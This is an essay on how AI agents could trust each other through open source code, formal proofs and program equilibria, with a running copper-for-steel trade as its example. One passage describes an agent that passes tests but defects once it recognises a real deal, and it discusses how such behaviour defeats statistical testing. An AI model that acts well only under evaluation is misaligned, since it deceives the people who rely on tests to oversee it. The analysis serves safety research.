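# Provable guarantees and open source code as a basis for trust between AI systems

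## What one AI system needs to know before it trusts another

A provable guarantee about an AI system is a claim that the system has a stated property in every case that a stated model allows, together with a proof that others can check. Open source code here means code that the other party can read, whatever its licence. One AI system could use both to decide whether to rely on another, by reading its program and checking a proof of what the program does, whereas people have to rely on contracts and each other's facial expressions. Game theorists and logicians have worked out much of the theory, and most of the practical tools come from computer security.

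Suppose two AI agents buy and trade materials for different owners. One works for a shipyard with spare copper and too little steel, and the other works for a cable maker with spare steel and too little copper. They agree by message to swap. Each must release its shipment tonight, before it can see whether the other has done the same, and the sums are too small for either owner to sue over. Each shipment costs its sender €1,000 and is worth €3,000 to the recipient. Both owners gain if the swap goes through, but each gains more if its agent receives a shipment without sending one. What would the shipyard's agent need to know about the cable maker's agent before releasing the copper?

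### Reliance on a claim

Trust here means reliance on a claim about the counterpart's behaviour. The shipyard's agent (the relying party) trusts the cable maker's agent (the counterpart) if it releases the copper because of a claim such as "if I ship, it ships" and stands to lose if that claim is false. *Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents* (2026) starts from a similar idea, that trust arises where someone or something relies on an agent's output under uncertainty, and treats one agent's reliance on another separately. In ChatDev and MetaGPT, two systems in which several language-model agents split up a software project, each agent's output becomes the next one's input with little check on its meaning, so an early error can pass through several steps before a person sees it.

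In the swap, each agent relies on the other, but sometimes only one side needs to rely on the other. An auctioneer can publish the algorithm that picks the winner, so that bidders can rely on it, without learning anything about the bidders' programs. Caspar Oesterheld, who works on the game theory of AI systems at Carnegie Mellon University, gave this example to Filan (2026) in *49 - Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*.

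Trust usually rests on past conduct. *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents played repeated puzzle games. Checking a partner's answer cost a coin, and skipping the check risked a fatal mistake. The agents checked partners with a clean record far less than partners with no record, but a single early failure largely prevented this reduction. Reduced checking is a fair measure of trust because the agent bears the risk of being wrong, but that trust is still a prediction from a sample. A program can contain a line that makes it cheat on the tenth deal, and the first nine deals will look exactly as they would without that line. Someone who can read the program has a chance of finding it.

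Reputation is mostly second-hand evidence of an agent's past behavior, and it attaches to a name. The agent's owner can put a new program behind that name overnight. An owner with years of business to lose does have a reason to run an honest agent, but that is a fact about the owner's interests, and it doesn't help when nobody has dealt with the owner before.

Trust in this sense does not require shared goals. Contracts work between parties who care nothing for each other. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* gives the example of roommates who agree that whoever fails to clean up pays for the next cleaning service. It describes such mechanisms as "morality-agnostic" because they make cooperation consistent with each agent's selfish pursuit of its own payoff. Shared goals are also not enough for trust, since two agents that want exactly the same thing can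 still let each other down if one of them is wrong about what is in its warehouse.

### Three claims about a program

Suppose now that the cable maker sends over its agent's program, with a proof that the program ships whenever the shipyard's agent does. Three claims have to hold before the copper should leave the yard:

1. The program shown is the one that runs, and it will go on running until the deal is done.
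2. That program has the stated property.
3. The property, as modelled, gives the relying party what it wants in the world.

The swap can fail on any one of these while the other two hold. A dishonest cable maker could show one program and run another, or run the right one until five to midnight and then replace it. No proof about the text bears on this, because which program a machine is executing is a fact about the machine. (Remote attestation, a signed statement by a machine's hardware about which software it has loaded, gives some evidence of it.)

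Whether the program has the stated property is a mathematical question, so a proof can answer it. How much a proof adds depends on the program. A person can read ten lines of trading rules and see what they do. A neural network is also a program, but its behaviour depends on a vast array of numbers set by training, and a person learns very little from reading them.

A program can have the property that was proved and still not produce the outcome its user wants. The proof may show that the program sends a release order to the warehouse, when the shipyard wants steel of the right grade on a lorry. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, describes the same kind of failure in an imagined tool for proving inequalities, which returns a correct formal proof of a weaker statement than the mathematician intended. A checker would accept that proof even though it doesn't establish the result the mathematician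 wanted.

All this also assumes that the cable maker hands over the whole program. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) call that a strong assumption in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*. Outsiders may be able to query a deployed model without seeing its weights (the numbers learned in training), and two agents may know little about each other beyond the fact that they share a company or model family.

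### How good a guarantee has to be

The swap is a Prisoner's Dilemma, a two-player game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. (People often credit the name to Tucker; the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* traces its first appearance in print to Luce and Raiffa in 1957.) In the swap, cooperating means shipping the goods and defecting means keeping them. The shipyard's payoff comes first in each cell.

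| | Cable maker cooperates | Cable maker defects |
|---|---|---|
| Shipyard cooperates | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| Shipyard defects | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

The entries follow from the two numbers already given. A player who ships loses 1 and a player who receives gains 3, so each player nets 2 if both cooperate. If only one cooperates, the defector gains 3 and the cooperator loses 1. Oesterheld described the same game to Filan as a choice between raising one's own payoff by 1 and raising the other player's by 3. His totals are all one point higher, so the differences between outcomes are the same.

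With the other player's move held fixed, defecting is always worth exactly 1 more than cooperating. But the move need not stay fixed if the other player's program can read one's own. Let p be the chance that the counterpart cooperates if the relying party cooperates, and q the chance that it cooperates if the relying party defects. The relying party can then expect:

- from cooperating, 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1
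- from defecting, 3q

An AI system gains 3 if its counterpart cooperates and loses 1 by cooperating itself. If p is the probability that the counterpart cooperates when the system does, and q the probability that it cooperates when the system doesn't, then cooperating has the higher expected payoff when 3p − 1 > 3q. This means the system's cooperation has to raise the probability of the counterpart's by more than 1/3.

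Only the difference between p and q matters. A counterpart that ships no matter what has p = q = 1, and the best reply is to keep the copper and take 3. A proof that the counterpart always cooperates is therefore no reason to cooperate with it. The property worth proving is that its cooperation depends on yours. Two programs that cannot read each other, which Levine calls opaque players, also have p = q, so both defect, as in the classical result. Copies of a single program are a disputed exception. Hofstadter argued in the 1980s that a player facing its own double should still cooperate, calling this "superrationality". When programs can read each other, as Duclaux and colleagues point out, a player's choice of program can affect what the opponent does, so p and q can differ.

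Suppose the guarantee is that the counterpart ships if and only if the shipyard's agent ships, and that it holds with probability r. If it fails, the counterpart ships with probability s, whatever the shipyard's agent does. The counterpart then ships with probability p = r + (1 − r)s if the agent ships and q = (1 − r)s if it does not, so p − q = r. Cooperation is therefore the better choice if the guarantee has a better than one-in-three chance of holding, for any value of s.

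The one-third threshold is low, but it applies to the chance that all three claims hold together. If each holds with a chance of 70 per cent, independently of the others, all three hold with a chance of about 34 per cent, and the swap is barely worth making. The threshold also rises with the stakes, so a guarantee that is good enough for a load of copper may be far too weak for a power grid. If a lone cooperator loses 10 instead of 1, and a counterpart whose guarantee has failed always keeps its goods, the relying party expects 2r − 10(1 − r) from shipping and 0 from keeping. Shipping is then the better choice only if r is above five sixths.

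### Programs, proofs and proof checkers

Source code is the text in which a programmer writes the instructions that make up a program. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, builds his theory on a point from John von Neumann's early work on computer design, that a program is both a set of instructions to execute and a file to read. One program can therefore read another's source code, compare it with its own, and act on the result. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, use the term "open-source agent" for a program whose source code other programs can read.

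Comparing texts is a crude way to learn about behaviour, because two programs that differ only by a stray space can do the same thing and still fail to match. A program needs some way to reason about what another program does, and formal proof is the strictest way available. A formal proof is a finite list of statements, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier statements by a fixed rule. A proof checker is a program that confirms that every statement obeys the rules. Checking requires neither insight nor trust in whoever wrote the proof.

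In the set-up of Critch and colleagues, a proof checker receives the opponent's source code, a candidate proof and a hypothesis such as "the opponent cooperates with me", and returns true or false. The agent's search for a proof is deliberately crude. It goes through every possible string of characters in alphabetical order, up to a length limit, and submits each one to the checker. A low limit can prevent the agent from proving even obvious facts. For example, no formal proof that a program defects fits in ten characters, even if the program ignores its input and always defects, so an agent with that limit finds nothing. With a limit of a billion characters (about 200,000 pages, by the paper's estimate), the search succeeds. An agent that finds no proof of cooperation therefore can't conclude that its opponent will defect.

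The usual system for such proofs is Peano Arithmetic, the standard axioms of whole-number arithmetic. It can express claims about software because one can assign numbers to the texts of programs and to the steps of their execution. "This program returns 'cooperate' when it reads that one" then becomes a statement about whole numbers. The method works whatever language the programmer used, which is why Critch and colleagues prefer Peano Arithmetic to a purpose-built language.

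Consistency and soundness both matter to a party that means to act on a proof system's theorems. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. Under the ordinary rules of logic, an inconsistent system proves every statement, so it would prove both that the cable maker's agent ships and that it does not. Soundness is a stronger property, which a system has only if everything it proves is true. Adding a false axiom that Peano Arithmetic cannot refute produces a system that is consistent but unsound, and that system might prove that the agent ships when it does not.

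The relying party must assume that the proof system is sound, meaning that what it proves is true, at least for statements about what programs output. Duclaux and colleagues assume this from the start, so a successful proof search guarantees that the opponent behaves as proved. Levine attaches the same condition to the theorem that a certain proof-searching program never cooperates with a defector. Few mathematicians doubt that Peano Arithmetic is sound, but a proof checker does not establish this. It confirms only that a proof follows the rules, so the relying party must already believe that the rules lead only to truths.

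### Where the idea came from

The idea of players who read each other's programs is about forty years old, and people keep reinventing it. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, trace it through McAfee in 1984, Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, a section of a 1998 book by Rubinstein, and then Tennenholtz. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) points out that all four describe the same program, which cooperates if the opponent's program is equal to it and otherwise defects. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) notes that McAfee and Rubinstein also discussed programs that can reproduce their own text. A program needs this ability to make the comparison unless it is given a copy of itself. Tennenholtz had internet commerce in mind, where simple software agents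 already bid for people in eBay auctions, and he defined program equilibrium as a set of submitted programs such that no player gains by replacing only their own. Contributors to the web forum LessWrong reached similar ideas by asking how advanced AI systems might deal with one another. Wei Dai (2009) discussed the prisoner's dilemma there in *Newcomb's Problem vs. One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma*. Others discussed how one system could prove its source code to another, and a later post, *AI cooperation in practice*, described two programs that know each other's code and search for a proof that they will return the same answer. In 2012 a contributor reported, in *AI cooperation is already studied in academia as "program equilibrium"*, that much of this was already in the journals. The contributor had searched for earlier work with the wrong keywords, and a mathematician who searched on request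 had missed it too. Tennenholtz's paper turned up during a search for something else. Proof-based cooperation was the part the contributor could not find in the academic literature.

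## What a provable guarantee consists of

A proof can establish facts about a program, but the party relying on it cares about the program's effects in the world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) connects the two by building a guarantee from three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. A specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier supplies the evidence, ideally a proof that others can check, that the system meets the specification as long as the world behaves as the model describes.

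For the swap, the world model could be three statements: the cable maker's warehouse holds at least two tonnes of steel, a release order puts that steel on a lorry, and the lorry fails to arrive at most one night in a hundred. The specification could be that two tonnes of the right grade of steel arrive by morning if the shipyard's agent releases the copper. The verifier then has to show that the cable maker's agent sends a release order whenever the shipyard's agent sends one.

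Without a world model, a proof can only relate a program's inputs to its outputs, which is sometimes enough. Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models from those whose assumptions about the world are implicit in the training data (level 0), through causal models that human experts have audited (level 3), to models proved faithful to the laws of physics (level 4). Level 5 uses no world model, because the specification holds in every possible world. "This program returns 'cooperate' when it reads that one" is a claim of this kind, because it concerns only a program's input and output. Most theorems about programs that read each other are also of this kind, so they need no assumptions about the physical world.

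The specifications are also ranked, from the intuitions of a pool of human judges near the bottom to a formula that encodes everything people might want in every context at the top. Nobody has such a formula. The swap requires only level 3 of 7, a hand-written rule for one limited property.

### Proofs, proved bounds and test results

The strongest kind of verifier proves that the specification holds in every case the model allows. Inside the model, no chance of failure remains.

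A proved probability bound is weaker. It establishes that the true chance of failure, again inside the model, is at most a stated number. If the cable maker's agent provably sends the order and the lorry fails at most one night in a hundred, the steel arrives with probability at least 99 per cent. The 1 per cent comes from the haulier's records, so the bound is only as reliable as those records. Errors in the model also accumulate over time. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a model that is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. A policy proved to meet its specification for n steps in the model then meets it in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 0.001, this bound is about 90 per cent over 100 steps and 37 per cent over 1,000.

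Some methods prove only that an estimate of the risk would converge on a correct bound if the computation ran long enough. Nora Ammann, a co-author of the 2024 paper, concedes in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that one can't trust such an estimate at any given moment, because the computation may not yet have accounted for some possible failure.

Tests give statistical evidence. Suppose a system fails each test independently with probability f. It then passes n tests in a row with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on f is the value at which this probability drops to 5 per cent:

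(1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05, so f ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

Three hundred tests without a failure therefore put the failure rate below about 1 per cent, and a bound of one in a million takes three million such tests. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a self-driving car that has covered a million miles without an intervention probably fails less than once per million miles. But a car that fails once per million miles on average still has a 37 per cent chance of covering a million miles without a failure, and the 95 per cent upper bound after such a run is three failures per million miles.

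When the stakes are small, a few tests seem to be enough. The copper swap is worth making if the cable maker's agent matches the shipyard's move with a probability above one third, so its failure rate has to be below two thirds. Three trials without a failure establish that with 95 per cent confidence. If a lone cooperator loses 10 instead of 1, the failure rate has to be below one sixth, and establishing that with the same confidence takes 17 trials without a failure.

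But these bounds apply only to the failure rate in tests. Suppose the cable maker's agent keeps its steel whenever it concludes that a deal is real. Let a be the chance that it mistakes a test for a real deal, and d the chance that it recognises a real deal as one. It fails at rate a in tests and at rate d in use. If it passes all n tests, a is probably below 3/n, but d could still be anything. An agent that is good at distinguishing tests from real deals could pass three million tests and still keep its steel in the first real deal.

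Dalrymple and colleagues note that this makes it hard for tests to rule out a system that behaves well only under evaluation. The bound can also fail if conditions change. For example, human drivers may become more aggressive around self-driving cars once they are used to them, and the clean million miles would then be evidence about conditions that no longer hold. A proof that covers every input avoids the first problem because it holds whether or not an input looks like a test. It avoids the second only if the world model allows for aggressive drivers.

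### Rice's theorem and the relying party's right to refuse

Rice's theorem, published by the logician Henry Gordon Rice in 1953, seems to rule out such proofs. It states that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether the program has a given non-trivial behavioural property. A property is behavioural if it depends only on what a program outputs for each input, and non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it.

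No procedure can decide, for every program, whether it cooperates with the shipyard's agent. If one existed, it could also decide whether any program P eventually stops. For any P, we can write a new program that runs P, ignores the result, and then cooperates. The new program cooperates exactly if P stops, so the procedure would determine whether P stops, which Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do for every program.

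Several authors have drawn large conclusions from limits of this kind. Haider, in *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, cites incomputability and unverifiability among five reasons why complete control of advanced AI is unattainable. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) maintains that even if someone built a safe system, nobody could prove it safe. When it starts from Rice's theorem, the argument goes like this:

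1. An AI system is a program, and good conduct is a non-trivial behavioural property.
2. No procedure decides such a property for all programs.
3. So no procedure can establish whether this AI system has it.
4. A guarantee requires a procedure that establishes it.
5. So nobody can guarantee the behaviour of an AI system.

Premise 1 is reasonable if "good conduct" is precisely defined. Premise 2 is the theorem, but step 3 does not follow from it. Although no procedure works for *all* programs, one may work for this program and many others. For example, it is trivial to prove that a program consisting of the single line "cooperate" cooperates.

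A relying party can also accept only the programs that come with a valid proof, instead of judging every program. A proof checker always finishes because it goes through a finite list of steps, so Rice's theorem does not rule out this policy. However, the relying party will reject some programs that would have behaved well. For a property that covers infinitely many cases, such as "never releases steel without a matching order, whatever messages arrive", some programs have the property although the chosen proof system cannot prove it. Their owners have to write them differently. It is right for this burden to fall on the owners, since those who want to trade have every reason to write programs that are easy to prove things about.

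Haider's conclusion still holds after this reply, but it concerns complete control, which Haider defines as full predictability of an AI system's actions together with total adherence to safety requirements. The shipyard needs only one property of one program, so it can do without full predictability.

### Proof-carrying code

George Necula turned this policy of refusal into a working method in 1997, which he called proof-carrying code. A program comes with a proof of its safety, and the recipient checks the proof before running the program.

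1. The recipient publishes a policy, which is a set of rules about what the program may do, together with the logic in which authors must write their proofs. A simple policy is that a program may read and write only its own memory.
2. The author writes the program and annotates it where necessary. Loops need an invariant, a statement that stays true on every pass.
3. A fixed procedure goes through the program instruction by instruction and produces a logical formula. If the formula is true, the program obeys the policy.
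4. The author finds a proof of the formula and sends the program and the proof.
5. The recipient applies the same procedure to the program it has received, which yields the formula afresh, and checks that the proof establishes that formula.
6. If the check succeeds, the recipient runs the program.

Step 5 removes the need to trust the program's author, or to know who wrote it or why. If someone altered the program on the way, the recipient's formula changes too. Either the old proof no longer fits and the recipient rejects the program, or the proof still fits and the altered program obeys the policy anyway.

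Necula's early policies concerned low-level matters such as memory and data types. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) uses the term more broadly, for software that can produce on demand a proof that it meets a formal specification. In the swap, the shipyard would publish the requirement that the program send a release order whenever the shipyard's agent does, and the cable maker would have to find a proof that the program meets it.

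Finding a proof takes much more computation than checking one. A proof is a string of symbols, and the number of possible strings grows exponentially with their length. Even with an alphabet of two symbols, there are 2¹⁰⁰ strings of length 100, or about 10³⁰. A checker reads only one of them, once. Tegmark and Omohundro cite the verifier for MetaMath, a system for writing formal mathematics, which is 300 lines of Python and runs in time proportional to the length of the proof. People who write proofs avoid most of the exponential search by splitting a problem into parts. If a proof consists of two halves of length n, searching for each half separately involves 2ⁿ + 2ⁿ candidates instead of 2²ⁿ.

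This division of labour suits parties who don't trust each other. The counterpart, which knows its own program and wants the deal, searches for the proof. The relying party then checks it, and can use a checker small enough for a person to read in an afternoon. Tegmark and Omohundro would let AI systems write the programs and the proofs, but not the checker.

### What the seL4 proof covers

Until recently people wrote nearly all such proofs, which took a lot of work. The best-known result concerns seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that controls which programs may use which parts of memory. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues in Sydney announced a proof that seL4's C code, about 8,700 lines, does only what a formal specification allows. The kernel therefore never crashes through a programming error and never writes past the end of a memory buffer, a mistake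 that attackers have exploited for decades. Later proofs showed that the kernel enforces access rights, so a program without permission cannot alter another program's data or read it directly.

The 2009 proof took about 20 person-years, or one working day for about every two lines of C. Roughly half of that time went into tools that other projects could reuse. The proof was about 200,000 lines long, or 23 lines for each line of C. Verification revealed 144 defects in the code, after testing and early use had found 16.

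The team had to assume, without proof, that the C compiler translated the code correctly, that about 600 lines of assembly code were right, that the kernel started up properly, and that the processor and memory worked as their manuals describe. The trusted base is everything that must work correctly for a guarantee to hold but that the proof does not cover. It includes the proof checker and, in a sense, the specification, since a proof that the code matches a mistaken specification is of little use. A later proof about the compiled machine code shrank the trusted base by removing the compiler from it for some processors.

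It never disappears entirely, though, and what remains can matter. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems through physical properties of the hardware. In the best-known such attack, Rowhammer, a program reads certain memory cells so rapidly that bits flip in neighbouring cells it has no permission to access. This can happen even when the kernel's code is correct, because the error is in the world model, which describes memory as keeping its contents.

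If the cable maker ran its trading agent on seL4, the shipyard would have good reason to believe that other programs on the machine could not tamper with the agent. Showing that the agent ships would take a separate proof about the agent, with a trusted base that includes the kernel.

### Can anyone model the world well enough?

Researchers disagree about how far this method can reach. Tegmark and Omohundro argue that proof is the only dependable basis for controlling very capable AI. They say an adversary can forge evidence and manipulate beliefs but cannot prove a falsehood, however intelligent it is. They want proof checks built into secure hardware, so that a DNA synthesiser, a drone or a data centre would not act until it had checked a proof that the action was safe.

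They justify the word "only" by arguing that a computer has finitely many states, so if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a capable enough adversary may find it. The logic is sound for a fixed model of the machine. But the proof it implies exists may amount to a list of every state the machine can be in, and a single kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² of them, so failing to find a proof doesn't mean that a violation exists. The argument also doesn't cover attacks like Rowhammer, which come from outside the model.

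In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson (2024) argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that the physical world isn't one. Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars. This guaranteed that bugs would not make the software fail, but it did not guarantee a successful landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and according to one analysis Dickson cites, software accounts for about a fifth of the risk.

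His main example is a DNA synthesiser that provably never makes anything harmful. He argues that predicting what a new virus does to people would require simulating the virus and a human body over several years. A leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, objects that a world model only moves the problem, because someone must then show that the model matches the world. He would rather spend the time asking directly what could go wrong.

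Ammann answers that a model can be vague as long as it is never false. For example, a model might give only an upper limit for a temperature, such as 50 degrees. If the temperature does stay below that limit, a proof that relies on the limit holds, even though the model can't predict the temperature. Formal-methods researchers call such a model a sound over-approximation, because it allows everything that can happen and some things that can't. For the virus, Ammann suggests checking every protein it encodes against every protein on the surface of human cells, instead of simulating a body, and rejecting any virus with a protein that might let it enter a cell. The test would also reject some useful gene therapies, which Ammann accepts for the sake of caution.

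This is a good reply to the demand for whole-body simulation, but it leaves two problems. Somebody still has to establish that the model of protein binding never misses a match, which is a claim about chemistry that rests on experimental evidence. Dickson also mentions the danger of someone inserting DNA directly into human cells, which a virus-entry test doesn't address. Elsewhere in their paper, Dalrymple and colleagues make a more modest proposal for a synthesiser that provably cannot make *certain* pathogens. That is much easier to specify, but it doesn't cover pathogens that aren't on the list.

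The other half of the dispute is about specification. Dickson points out that even "misinformation" is hard to define, since a genuine photograph can mislead when shown out of context. The proponents mostly agree that specification is difficult. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the person who follows it, and people disagree about borderline cases. One could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it believes is harmful, but then someone has to find out what it believes. A measurable proxy for harm may work until a capable system optimises against it. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (Gabbay, 2026) proposes attaching checkable certificates to what AI agents do, but Gabbay warns that such a certificate doesn't show that the specification was the right one.

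Ammann responds by specifying less. One design pairs an unverified advanced controller with a simple backup. The system looks a couple of steps ahead and switches to the backup if the advanced controller is about to take it into a state from which the backup couldn't recover. The proof then needs to cover only the recovery, over a short time, rather than everything "safe" might mean. Replying to Dickson, Agustin Martinez Suñe objected that the approach doesn't promise a zero failure rate either, since the specification can itself be a limit on the probability of harm.

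These replies work best for power grids, supply chains and similar systems that engineers already understand. Ammann agrees, and grants that chatbots are a poor fit. They are weakest where people are part of the system. Ammann had described the approach as meant for AI systems that might be able to exploit human psychology, and a commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked how one would construct a sound over-approximation of human psychology. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest having the model include every way a person might behave, without assigning probabilities. This keeps the model true, but a model in which people might do anything will support few useful proofs.

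The dispute matters less for trust between AI systems than it might seem, because Dickson thinks proofs about software are worth having, and whether a program sends a release order when it reads another program is a question about software. His objections apply to the part about the lorry. The shipyard could ask for a proof of the order and rely on the haulier's record for the delivery, as it does with human suppliers.

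### Safeguarded AI after 2025

The largest funded attempt described in these debates has also moved towards software. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder where Dalrymple worked when the 2024 paper appeared, set up a programme to show that frontier AI could help build systems with verifiable safety guarantees. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the programme was to include £18 million for a single non-profit to develop the machine learning. ARIA's *TA2 Phase 2 programme solicitation call* scheduled that work for 2026 and 2027.

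It never began. In an interview dated 28 November 2025, ARIA (2025) said that it had abandoned the selection and would widen the programme's work on tools. The tools had been meant for controlling physical systems and would now be used to verify software and hardware more generally. A revision of May 2026 added a focus on cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2* describes an open-source toolkit that fleets of AI agents would use to produce formally verified work much faster than people can. As an example of what such agents can do, it cites Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit, a task estimated to take a human engineer 2 to 17 weeks.

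ARIA attributes the change to the rapid advance of AI, so it shouldn't be read as a concession to the critics. Still, the programme now concentrates on the kind of problem where the critics expected proofs to work. Tegmark (2025) reported in *Provably Safe AI* that his group was working on a similar problem, verifying the messaging app Signal, and that AI systems were increasingly able to write the proofs. The idea has moderate support among security specialists. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society what mattered most for the security of AI, and formal verification of security properties came ninth. The paper discloses that one of its authors co-founded a company that could profit from that recommendation.

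## Cooperation by matching or simulating the other program

In the copper-and-steel swap, each owner chooses a program and the two programs then choose the moves. Game theorists describe this with two games, one built on the other. The base game is the swap itself, in which player i has some moves and a payoff function uᵢ that depends on everyone's moves. In the program game, player i instead submits a program pᵢ, which receives the source code of the other programs and outputs a move, or a probability for each move. With two players, write p₁(p₂) for the move that p₁ outputs after reading p₂. The pair (p₁, p₂) is a program equilibrium if, for every program p′ that player 1 could submit instead,

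u₁(p₁(p₂), p₂(p₁)) ≥ u₁(p′(p₂), p₂(p′))

and the same condition holds for player 2. This is the usual definition of a Nash equilibrium, in which no player gains by changing strategy alone, with programs as the strategies. The term p₂(p′) makes the difference, because p₂ reads the new program and may respond to it.

The owners submit their programs without seeing each other's, so only the programs can read each other's code. Every program must also produce a move. Tennenholtz ensures this by using a programming language without loops, while *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* allows a program that never halts to count as defecting.

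### Cooperating only with an exact copy

The copy-matching program from the early papers takes two lines:

```
if the opponent's program = this program: cooperate
otherwise: defect
```

*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* calls this program CliqueBot. If both owners submit it, the texts match, both agents ship, and each owner nets 2. If the cable maker submits any other text, the shipyard's CliqueBot keeps the copper. The cable maker then gets 0 if it keeps its steel or −1 if it ships it, so it can't gain by deviating, and neither can the shipyard.

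The same trick supports many other outcomes. Tennenholtz proved that program equilibria can produce exactly the payoffs that are feasible and individually rational. Game theorists call this kind of result, that nearly any reasonable outcome can be stable, a folk theorem. Payoffs are feasible if some combination of strategies, possibly randomised, produces them. They are individually rational if every player gets at least its minimax value, the lowest payoff the others can hold it to when it responds as well as it can. In the swap this value is 0, because the counterpart can keep its goods and the player's best response is to keep its own.

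In the proof, every player submits the same program. It contains a strategy for each player and, for each possible deviator, a punishment that holds the deviator to its minimax value. The program compares all the submitted texts with its own. If one player's text differs, it punishes that player. Otherwise, it plays its owner's strategy. The punishment happens in the same round as the deviation, whereas in a repeated game it would have to wait until the next round.

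Some of these equilibria are very unequal. If the shipyard's agent ships with probability x and the cable maker's with probability y, the owners can expect payoffs of 3y − x and 3x − y, and the theorem covers every case in which neither payoff is negative. Oesterheld gave Filan the example of one player who always cooperates and another who cooperates 60 per cent of the time. If the shipyard's agent is the one that always cooperates, the shipyard can expect 0.8 and the cable maker 2.4. The shipyard's owner may resent this, but any other program would trigger the punishment and bring in at most 0.

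Mutual defection is also an equilibrium outcome, since payoffs of 0 and 0 meet both conditions. Two programs that defect without reading anything form an equilibrium, because an unconditional defector won't ship whatever program it faces. Open code therefore makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. An owner who expects to meet a defector could switch to CliqueBot without lowering their payoff, since CliqueBot defects against defectors too, but the switch raises it only if the other owner happens to choose the same text.

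And it really has to be the same text. Suppose a programmer at the cable maker adds a comment, which is a note to human readers that the machine ignores:

```
# checked by Maria, 3 March
if the opponent's program = this program: cooperate
otherwise: defect
```

Both programs still follow the same rule, but their texts no longer match, so both agents keep their goods and each owner gets 0 instead of 2. This outcome is not an equilibrium, because either owner could get 2 by copying the other's text. If both copy at the same time, they swap texts, which still don't match.

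Owners who talk beforehand can agree to use the same program text, but Oesterheld told Filan he worries about people who write more complicated programs independently and at different times. One of them might write "if the programs differ, defect, otherwise cooperate", which is the same rule in a different order, so the texts wouldn't match and both programs would defect. The programs could strip out comments and spaces before comparing, but Rice's theorem rules out a general test of whether two programs behave alike. Both owners would also have to apply every bug fix at the same moment.

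### Running the other program

The shipyard cares about what the cable maker's program does, regardless of how its code is written. So the shipyard's agent could run that program and copy its move. This works if the cable maker's program doesn't simulate another program. It also works if the shipyard publishes its program first, because the cable maker then knows that the shipyard's agent will copy its own agent's move, so it does best by shipping.

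Simulating the other program and copying its move fails if both owners submit a program that does this. To find its move, the shipyard's program runs the cable maker's, which runs the shipyard's, which runs the cable maker's again. Each run waits for the one inside it, and none ever finishes. A faster computer wouldn't help, because the two rules don't determine the answer. If each agent copies the other, they could both ship or both keep their goods.

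Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, repaired this with a biased coin. His program, the ε-grounded program, has a small number ε built into it:

```
with probability ε: cooperate
otherwise: run the opponent's program on this program
           and copy its move
```

Two of these programs always cooperate with each other. Eventually one of the nested runs takes the ε branch and cooperates without simulating, and every run outside it copies that move. The chance of exactly k nested simulations is (1 − ε)ᵏε, so the average number is (1 − ε)/ε. Including the original run, the average is 1/ε runs, or 100 if ε is 0.01.

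Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's last move. The program simulates the earlier rounds, so two strangers can use the strategy in a single deal. Other strategies that respond only to the opponent's last move convert into programs in the same way.

Could the cable maker do better with some other program? Let c be the probability that its program ships after reading the shipyard's ε-grounded program. The shipyard's agent then ships with probability ε + (1 − ε)c, and the cable maker expects

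3[ε + (1 − ε)c] − c = 3ε + (2 − 3ε)c

As long as ε is below 2/3, this payoff rises with c and reaches its maximum of 2 when c = 1. The cable maker would also get 2 by using the ε-grounded program, so it gains nothing by deviating. If ε is above 2/3, always keeping the steel yields 3ε, which is more than 2. The 2/3 cutoff follows from the one-third threshold, because cooperating with the ε-grounded program raises its chance of cooperating from ε to 1, an increase of 1 − ε.

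An agent that always defects can still exploit the ε branch. With ε at 0.01, it gains €30 per deal on average and the shipyard loses €10, which seems an acceptable loss for the repair.

This program is much less fragile than CliqueBot. It responds only to the other program's output, so comments and spaces don't matter, and the two owners can choose different values of ε. It works on a neural network that nobody can interpret, because it only needs to run the network. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* shows that this program also cooperates with programs that look for a proof of cooperation, whereas CliqueBot defects against all of these.

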